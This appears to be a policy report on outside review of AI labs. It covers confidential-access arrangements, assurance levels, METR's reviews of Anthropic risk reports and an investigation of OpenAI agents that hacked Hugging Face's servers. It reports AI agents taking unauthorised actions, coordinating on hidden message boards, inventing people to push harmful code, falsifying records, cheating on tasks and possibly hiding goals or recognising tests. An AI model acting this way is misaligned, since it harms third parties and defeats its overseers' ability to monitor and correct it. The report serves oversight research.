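A lab could give the reviewer a monitored company laptop. The documents stay on the lab's systems, and the laptop records which files the reviewer opens and can block copying. The reviewer has time to read carefully, but could still photograph the screen. The lab can also see which pages the reviewer rereads, so it may guess the criticism and prepare a reply before the reviewer finishes writing. An independent organisation could hold the logs instead, and open them only if it suspected a leak.

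A lab can control its secrets more tightly when reviewers work on its premises. They might read in a supervised room and leave all their notes there. Working on-site also makes it easier for reviewers to talk to staff and ask for records that nobody thought to provide, as METR could during its six days at OpenAI.

The lab could restrict the review because it controls the building, the schedule and perhaps the notes. GovAI recommends agreeing on access rights before a review starts, so that the lab cannot narrow them when the reviewer finds something awkward. It also warns that overly restrictive terms can prevent reviewers from following up on unexpected findings. A fixed list of permitted files would therefore be a mistake. Reviewers could instead have a right to anything relevant to the claim, with an independent mediator to settle disputes quickly.

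Before a merger, companies may need to study each other's sensitive information, but they will still be competitors if the deal collapses. They therefore put the information in a clean room, which is an isolated room or computer system, and let a small "clean team" analyse it. The team's members stay out of business decisions in which they could exploit what they have learned.

A lab could let a clean team read its training methods and tell a wider panel whether those methods support its safety claim. The panel would not see the methods, so it would have to rely on the team's reading of them. Barring team members from joining rival labs afterwards would also be difficult, since few people have the right expertise and many of them may want to work at another lab.

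Splitting material among reviewers limits what any one person can leak. One might examine biological risks, another computer security and a third the training process. But errors that involve two of these areas become harder to find. Anthropic, for example, accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the production code might have thought the fault minor, and one who saw only the safety claim would not have known about it. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit. The lead auditor would have to know enough about every part to notice such errors, and so could leak more than any other reviewer.

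Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to show any outsider and pass on a summary or analysis. A reviewer could ask how many employees had objected to a risk rating, and why, without reading their messages. Claude's review of Anthropic's August risk report relied on a similar arrangement.

A summary from the lab's own model is poor evidence about whether that model deceives people. Even a reliable model may leave out a detail that seems trivial but would have made an expert suspicious. Reviewers could reduce both problems by running another developer's model inside the lab's network, then reading a random sample of the originals under supervision. There is little evidence yet on how many important details such summaries omit.

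### Government evaluators

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for their governments. A government can employ people with security clearances who know classified facts about weapons, and it has long experience protecting secrets, both of which a private auditor would find hard to match.

These institutes can work more closely with a lab than most testers do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact at critical times and frequent technical discussions, and says the long collaboration exposed more complex weaknesses than a single test could have. OpenAI has had CAISI evaluate its models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. In July 2025, OpenAI and CAISI also looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users.

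Much of this work helps labs fix their products, which is useful but different from telling a lab it has misjudged a danger. But the institutes can also publish alarming conclusions. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI was the only non-American body with access to assess Claude Mythos, and within a week it published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already decided Mythos was too dangerous to release, so the institute and the company broadly agreed in this case.

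UK AISI's access is voluntary, as the title *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* implies, and a lab can decline to give it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. One AI agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to argue for the change. A human rejected the code, and investigators found that the episode did no harm outside the test.

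AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic said failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the episode. It is unclear whether the episode led to the decision on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said it was working to make more widely available. In October, UK AISI described security changes to its own evaluations and said work remained.

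Clearances also limit what an evaluator can tell everyone else. CEPA notes that other governments don't want to depend on classified American assessments any more than on the companies' own claims. The EU may seek deeper access for itself. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules would allow the European Commission to get model weights, the systems that run them, and every level of access a company gives its own employees.

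### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels by access, time and methods. The cost estimates below are very uncertain, and the dates are those the paper gave in January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several model versions; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety measures | Abilities that need sophisticated testing; deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
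| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; safety cases, decision records and past incidents; interviews across teams | Negligence; selective use of good results; rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware supply | Possibly early 2027 |
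| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several audit teams; tamper-evident records; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can support a limited claim, such as that a three-week test found no evidence of a particular ability. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the lab's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch a lab that reports only its best results, but they still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors drop much of that assumption. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

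The paper counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. AAL-2 seems to be running late. No publicly known audit had clearly met the whole standard by mid-2026, and none has since, though the access that four labs gave METR for its later risk report covers part of what AAL-2 requires. The paper's date for AAL-2 depended on better protection for labs' intellectual property, and the first enclave trial with a real secret model came only in August.

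Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could carry out AAL-2 audits if their contracts give them enough access and time. AAL-3 in early 2027 looks very unlikely. It would require continuous monitoring, a reliable account of all the lab's computing power, and funding from someone other than the lab. The paper gave that date only on the condition that large investments began soon. Tests of a light model on one chip fall far short of the automated, company-wide checks that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need.

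### An example: could the model help a novice build a weapon?

Suppose a lab claims that its new model cannot materially help a novice build a biological weapon. The access a critic needs depends on whether the lab means that the model lacks the ability or that safeguards prevent people from using it.

If the lab claims that the model lacks the ability, remote testing is probably enough. Specialists would put questions to a helpful-only version with the filters off and read its chain of thought. They would also need permission to fine-tune it, in case ordinary questions didn't reveal what it knows. Their questions should stay hidden from the lab, ideally in an enclave. The specialists wouldn't need the weights or details of how the lab trained the model.

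Expert questions measure knowledge, though, and a novice with the right facts may still fail in a laboratory. A better test would give two groups of novices harmless tasks that require similar skills. One group would use the model and the other only ordinary sources. Black-box access is enough for this test, but recruiting and supervising the participants would take much longer than a week.

If the model did badly on both tests, the claim would have good support. Critics would still have to trust that the lab had supplied its most capable version and that the model had not deliberately underperformed. They could use grey-box access to test for deliberate underperformance, but could not rule it out completely.

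If the model did well with its filters off, the lab would have to rely on its safeguards, which are harder to check. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past the filters and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be 1%, because the chance of 300 failures in a row would then be 0.99^300, or about 5%. With that success rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A lab can reduce that chance by banning people after a few suspicious requests, but testers need to make many such requests to find out how well the filters work.

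The filters must also be running everywhere. Anthropic's filters were off for nearly a year on platforms that its contractors used, and testers of the public product could not have discovered this. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a correct finding about one part of a company as if it applied to the whole. To avoid this error, reviewers would need a list of every place where the model runs, with the settings and logs for each. That requires supervised access to documents and staff, at roughly AAL-2. Even then, they would probably check only a sample, and they would be trusting the lab to have listed every place.

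They would also have to trust that nobody will steal the weights and remove the safeguards, and that the next update won't weaken the safeguards. The reviewers may still disagree about what "materially" means. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% has tripled it, yet 97% of novices would still fail. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people might try and how much harm one success would do, which nobody can learn from better access to the model.

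## Outside reviews of labs' written risk reports

Reviewers of a risk report challenge the lab's argument directly. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three such arguments by Anthropic and described its methods in enough detail to show how a review works.

### How a reviewer challenges a written argument

The lab sends the reviewer the full text, with its planned redactions marked. The reviewer divides the argument into separate claims, because the conclusion may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. For each major claim, METR judges whether Anthropic gave enough information to assess it, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether METR agrees with it. METR has said that several of Anthropic's claims were badly argued but true.

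METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change the report's main conclusion, while a critical one probably would. Before grading an objection, the reviewers question the lab's staff and ask for the records behind the text. The reviewers drop some objections at this stage because the lab had good evidence that it left out of the report.

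The reviewers also assess the redactions, including how much the lab cut, whether its stated reasons fit the material, and whether secrecy is worth the loss to the public. They also check whether any hidden passage bears on their own disagreements with the lab. This last check is especially important because a lab could mislead readers just by cutting the evidence against itself.

The lab then reads a draft of the review, answers the objections or corrects its report, and checks the review for secrets before publication. This helps the lab fix mistakes, but someone who reads only the corrected report may think the lab got everything right the first time. METR therefore published two versions of each of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic. The first assesses the report as METR originally received it, and the second takes account of Anthropic's changes. METR advises people to read the first.

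### The pilot report of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's policy did not require the report, and Anthropic (2025) described the outside review of it as a trial of a possible future accountability process.

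For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and its evidence that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an important threshold for autonomy. METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought.

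METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist so that they could spot false answers. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. This is mildly reassuring, but one interview can check very little about a whole company, and METR could not publish the answers for others to examine.

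The checklist did expose one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its thinking, so METR asked for details. Anthropic then investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about what reasoning Opus 4 could do without writing it down. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought this left out simpler reasoning, such as recognising a test. If Opus 4 could recognise tests without mentioning it, Anthropic's alignment tests would be less informative than the company believed. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. It still agreed that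 the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

Anthropic's redactions were small, and it marked each one in the text. METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that the company had made no unmarked cuts. The only redactions that affected METR's assessment concerned how much Opus 4 had improved on an earlier model and how it differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power. Readers were not given the figure, and METR could not directly verify it.

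### Two versions of the Claude Opus 4.6 review

Anthropic announced the public version of its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026, and METR began its official review the following day. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points and sent it a draft on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

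Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. METR agreed with the first claim but was uncertain about the second. That uncertainty greatly weakens the first claim as evidence that the model lacks such goals, because a model capable of hiding them could have passed the assessment anyway.

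METR gave two main reasons for doubt. First, it expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that many test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. Second, METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Cheating on a software task is far less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but it made METR suspect that the assessment had missed other bad behaviour.

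METR withdrew two significant objections after Anthropic revised its report. The original report had treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, as the main plausible source of dangerous goals, and METR pointed out that other stages of training could produce them too. METR had also asked Anthropic to state more clearly, preferably in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. After the revision, METR remained uncertain whether the model could fool the assessment.

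Some of Anthropic's private answers raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undiscovered errors. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for bad incentives in its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic human check of that 4% removed most of METR's concern.

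Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

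The agreement gave Anthropic a general power to veto the review. Anthropic did not use it, and the only redaction it obtained made the wording of one minor objection vaguer, to reveal less about how it had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, from the start, that it was doing the review. If Anthropic had vetoed it, outsiders would therefore have noticed that the review was missing, but they would not have known what Anthropic objected to. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

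METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its confidence was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is sensible to use, but a reviewer advising a company before a release would not have it.

### The dispute over automated research

METR's most critical review concerned part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, and its less capable models, were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In simplified form, the argument ran:

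1. Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It was therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so the model was not close to automating dangerous research elsewhere.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

The first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had maxed out most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Anthropic asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR points out in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that someone who chose this answer might have thought the chance was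 anywhere from 0% to almost 50%.

The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The table with the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, given its earlier trials of AI and programmers' productivity.

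Five of the 16 did not initially choose the lowest answer. According to Anthropic's system card, three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Still, contacting only the people who gave alarming answers biases the result, because anyone who misread the question in the other direction did not get the same chance to correct their answer.

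One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but a missing answer cannot be counted as a "no". METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of the same survey in its Opus 4.6 review, but discovered the missing answer only when it returned to the subject.

METR accepted that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, but thought this was not enough to show that the risk was low. AI progress could speed up enormously before full automation, for example if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction. This objection fits Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which counts a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly caused by automation, as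 crossing the threshold even if people still do some of the work. Anthropic had looked for signs of acceleration, but its main argument did not rule out this intermediate case. On the third step, METR thought AI research probably was an early indicator for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to give explicit reasons.

Even so, METR agreed with the conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. But METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. In that case, it would also have asked for much more information, and might have graded some issues as critical if Anthropic had not supplied it. The published review therefore found no critical issues partly because METR had evidence that was not in Anthropic's report.

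Anthropic responded to the criticism mostly in private. It gave METR details of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR considered meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. METR also expected Anthropic to correct its report by acknowledging the missing answer and describing the tool improvements as "modest". On that basis, METR dropped two objections from its updated review. The corrections would describe the survey more accurately, but the survey would still be weak evidence.

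The number of objections fell between METR's earlier and later versions of all three reviews:

| Anthropic's argument | Review period | Issues in the earlier version | Issues in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February to March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
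| Automated research section | 6 March to May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

The totals are only a rough guide, since a reviewer can divide one complaint into several, and some issues in the later pilot review were new. But the reviews clearly led to corrections. Objections that called for new experiments or a better survey led to less change, since a company can't produce those in a week of editing. All three reviews also ended after the models were in use, so they could not have influenced the original decisions to release them.

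### The Frontier Risk Report

When METR reviews a lab's argument, it works mostly within the lab's choice of threats and claims. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and examined how each company used AI internally, whether or not the company planned to release the models.

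METR studied the models and internal information that the companies shared, then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report using the approved material, public evidence and its own tests. METR organised the common findings around whether the agents had the means to cause harm, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed.

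This arrangement gave METR more editorial independence than its reviews of Anthropic had. The companies could not veto the public report, and received a draft as a courtesy only a week before planned publication. After reading their comments, METR made minor changes for accuracy and added some information.

A company could leave without any public announcement until it approved the use of its non-public information. The companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. These concessions may have persuaded four competitors to take part. They also protect the company with the weakest safeguards, because a reader who learns of a problem at one of the four cannot tell which company to press for a solution.

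### What the redaction summary statement is worth

In a redaction summary statement attached to the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. Readers can't inspect the redacted material, so they are relying on METR, which has seen it.

The statement covers only information that the companies showed METR and then withheld from the public. METR could truthfully make the same statement even if a company had never mentioned an embarrassing incident to it. The statement also doesn't cover facts that would have mattered to someone else's conclusions. METR acknowledges that its judgment of what was important was subjective, and that the companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims.

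METR also has a reason to be lenient. It says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the exercise's design and some smaller decisions, including which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out poorly supported claims is normal editing, but a reviewer who needs the company's future cooperation may be quicker to decide that a claim is poorly supported.

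An example with invented numbers shows how much a reviewer's independence matters. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that the companies have hidden something important. An independent reviewer issues a clean statement in 95% of cases where the companies have hidden nothing important, and mistakenly issues one in 30% of cases where they have. After a clean statement, the chance that they are hiding something important falls to about 7%. If the reviewer is so anxious to keep its access that it issues a clean statement in 80% of the cases where they have hidden something important, the chance falls only to about 17%, and readers have learned very little from the statement.

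Nobody knows which figures fit METR. It has been open about these pressures and has said that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, so it's probably closer to the independent reviewer than to the anxious one. But it has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, so readers can't tell from that record whether it would publicly contradict that conclusion if the danger were high.

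A second reviewer that did not need the companies' cooperation could read a sample of the redactions and say whether it agreed with METR. The companies could also mark every redaction where it occurs and give a reason for it, as Anthropic does in its own reports. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Anthropic's commitment and the reports since August

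Anthropic's policy now sets out who can carry out a full external review. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests, including how they can mislead. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. Their organisation's income, reputation and success should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. METR's remarks about its relationships with labs suggest that even a non-profit may struggle to meet the spirit of these rules.

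Reviewers would receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. They could criticise both the report and the company's conduct during the review, as long as they did not disclose confidential information. This clearly improves on the veto Anthropic held in early 2026. But executives normally approve a report before the board sees it, so the review could easily arrive after the main decision. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

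Anthropic says it will work towards making such reviews a regular practice. For now, one is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a significantly redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which GovAI calls a very high bar. If the trust never requests a review, the first compulsory one could come when AI is already transforming research, which would be a bad time to discover that 30 days is too short.

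Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The trust had been given the power to request an outside review in April but had not used it, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one for the next report. In September, The Next Web listed an external review first among what could settle doubts about the report. Claude's review of the report was useful but did not count as external challenge.

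METR did test Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, and Anthropic said the findings were consistent with its view that the risk from automated research was low. Those tests are evidence about one model's abilities, but they don't show whether an outsider who read the unredacted August report would accept its reasoning on misalignment, where Anthropic had raised its rating.

Anthropic also planned an independent METR review of the summer's incidents, in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It said it wanted that review and its own analysis to be thorough, and promised to share more in the coming weeks. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether Anthropic would put comparable training runs or deployments on hold until METR finished, as OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold after an incident of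 its own. Anthropic's policy does not require it to wait for an outside reviewer.

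## The investigation inside OpenAI and the dismissals that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and three outsiders spent six days in its offices that summer. They started from raw records of what the agents had done, rather than from a written argument by the company, as METR had in its reviews of Anthropic. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. About five weeks after they published it, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, including the one who had been METR's technical contact.

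### What the investigators could and could not examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their terms in some detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. It covered seven questions:

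1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, which could have helped shift blame onto the test. It was still worth asking, because an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the way the instructions required, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

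The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier proposal: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The two sides also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but they had no mandate to say whether OpenAI had misjudged the danger, which limited the exercise as an external challenge.

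The investigation officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the outsiders reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but both were outside the investigation's scope.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

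The investigators also could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Without access to the model, the investigators could not change a detail of the test and see whether the agents still attacked.

### How repeat visits changed the report

OpenAI and the investigators had planned a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, after they raised questions about the data.

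| Visit | New evidence or help | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts (records of individual agents' actions and reasoning) that OpenAI had selected | The investigators wrote a first report and asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together |
| 5–6 August | An explanation of how OpenAI had selected the transcripts; faster use of its models | They ran more experiments, worked out approximate times for individual actions, and noted in a second report that the data were incomplete |
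| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the main message board | They could estimate how much of the activity they had seen, and they corrected earlier mistakes |

OpenAI had found the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. That was a sensible way to learn how the intrusion happened, but it favoured agents that took part, so it was a poor guide to how agents typically behaved. The larger set came from a simple search for contact with the message board, which let Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

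To check for missing evidence, the investigators also took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though gaps within individual transcripts meant they could see only a little over 90%. Because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, the check is better at catching accidental gaps than deliberate ones.

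Some of the corrections were basic. The term "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the investigators had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work. Someone who read only the first report could have misunderstood which agents were coordinating the others.

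Even six days was very short for so much evidence. To read all of the approximately 1,300 transcripts in that time, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only some of it.

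The AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made their account too charitable. They didn't notice it lying but weren't confident they would have. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. Another developer's model would have been a more independent reader, if OpenAI had been willing to show it unredacted records.

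### OpenAI's control over the published version

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase.

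Paraphrases are weaker evidence of what an agent intended than its original words, because they already contain the investigators' interpretation and readers can't check it against the original. OpenAI also withheld figures on the length of the transcripts and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to the redaction summary statement, OpenAI cut nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions.

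OpenAI's feedback covered more than secrets, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They added a footnote acknowledging their own incentives. METR generally needs to stay on good terms with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting ...", but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

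This admission makes the report more credible in one way, since most organisations would have kept quiet about it. But readers don't know which decisions it refers to. The investigators may have only softened some wording, or they may have moved an unfavourable finding from the summary to the appendix. A list of the changes OpenAI requested would help readers judge, and it could describe changes to confidential passages in general terms.

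### Was the scope too narrow?

US Senator Blumenthal (2026) made many of the critics' arguments in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Citing the *New York Times*, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, allowed access to data on only one week and limited other access.

The complaint about the single week is close to what the investigators themselves reported. "Dictated" is harsher than their account supports, since six of the questions closely matched METR's earlier proposal. But METR had little bargaining power, because OpenAI could have refused to let anyone in.

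Blumenthal also pointed to evidence from outside the investigation. Other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of the activity by June and cut off access. If so, much of the activity probably happened before the period that METR and Redwood studied. Wijk and colleagues had found some communication away from the main message board and thought it was a small minority. Even if that is correct for the week of the attack, it may be weak evidence about the weeks before.

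The exclusion of a "broader pattern" matters because, if OpenAI's agents had been doing similar things for months, its judgments about several models might be wrong. If the attack instead resulted from one badly designed test, OpenAI could mostly fix the problem by changing the test. Blumenthal quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that, inside the company, "related incidents have been happening for a while". That remark is a good reason to let an investigator look for a pattern, though it doesn't establish one by itself.

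He asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information, and whether they had received full logs for the whole operation. He also called for mandatory independent audits, which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

Arnold and Llerena propose a federal AI incident investigator with subpoena power, the legal power to demand evidence. The investigator could pursue the questions that OpenAI and METR left out without worrying about being invited back. It could have obtained records from May and June even if OpenAI preferred to discuss only July, and might have established more firmly when managers learned of the earlier activity.

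However, a demand for evidence works best when the investigator knows what to ask for. Here the outsiders learned what was missing by working with OpenAI's staff, who then assembled better data. A company under legal threat might hand over no more than the subpoena names and tell its employees to speak only through lawyers. A federal office would also need some of the few people able to analyse millions of lines of AI reasoning.

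Wijk and colleagues defend voluntary access mainly because of its timing. They arrived while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and they think it is very valuable to involve independent researchers that early. They also praise OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and call the exercise an excellent precedent. Some technical evidence had already become hard to recover. For example, OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power it had, so the investigators had to estimate them.

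Their argument is strong for the first few weeks but weaker on what should happen afterwards. An early voluntary investigation could establish the facts while records are fresh, and a body with legal powers could then investigate whatever the company had excluded. Companies might become less willing to invite outsiders if the findings could lead to a subpoena. But a company that expects a federal investigator anyway gains little by keeping METR out.

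Future investigations may also have less evidence. Blumenthal noted that OpenAI had described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". He added that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, had warned that technical changes in Astra could make such investigations harder. The July investigation depended heavily on reasoning that agents had written down, and even investigators with legal powers cannot obtain reasoning that a model never wrote.

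### Three dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper described the issue as alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

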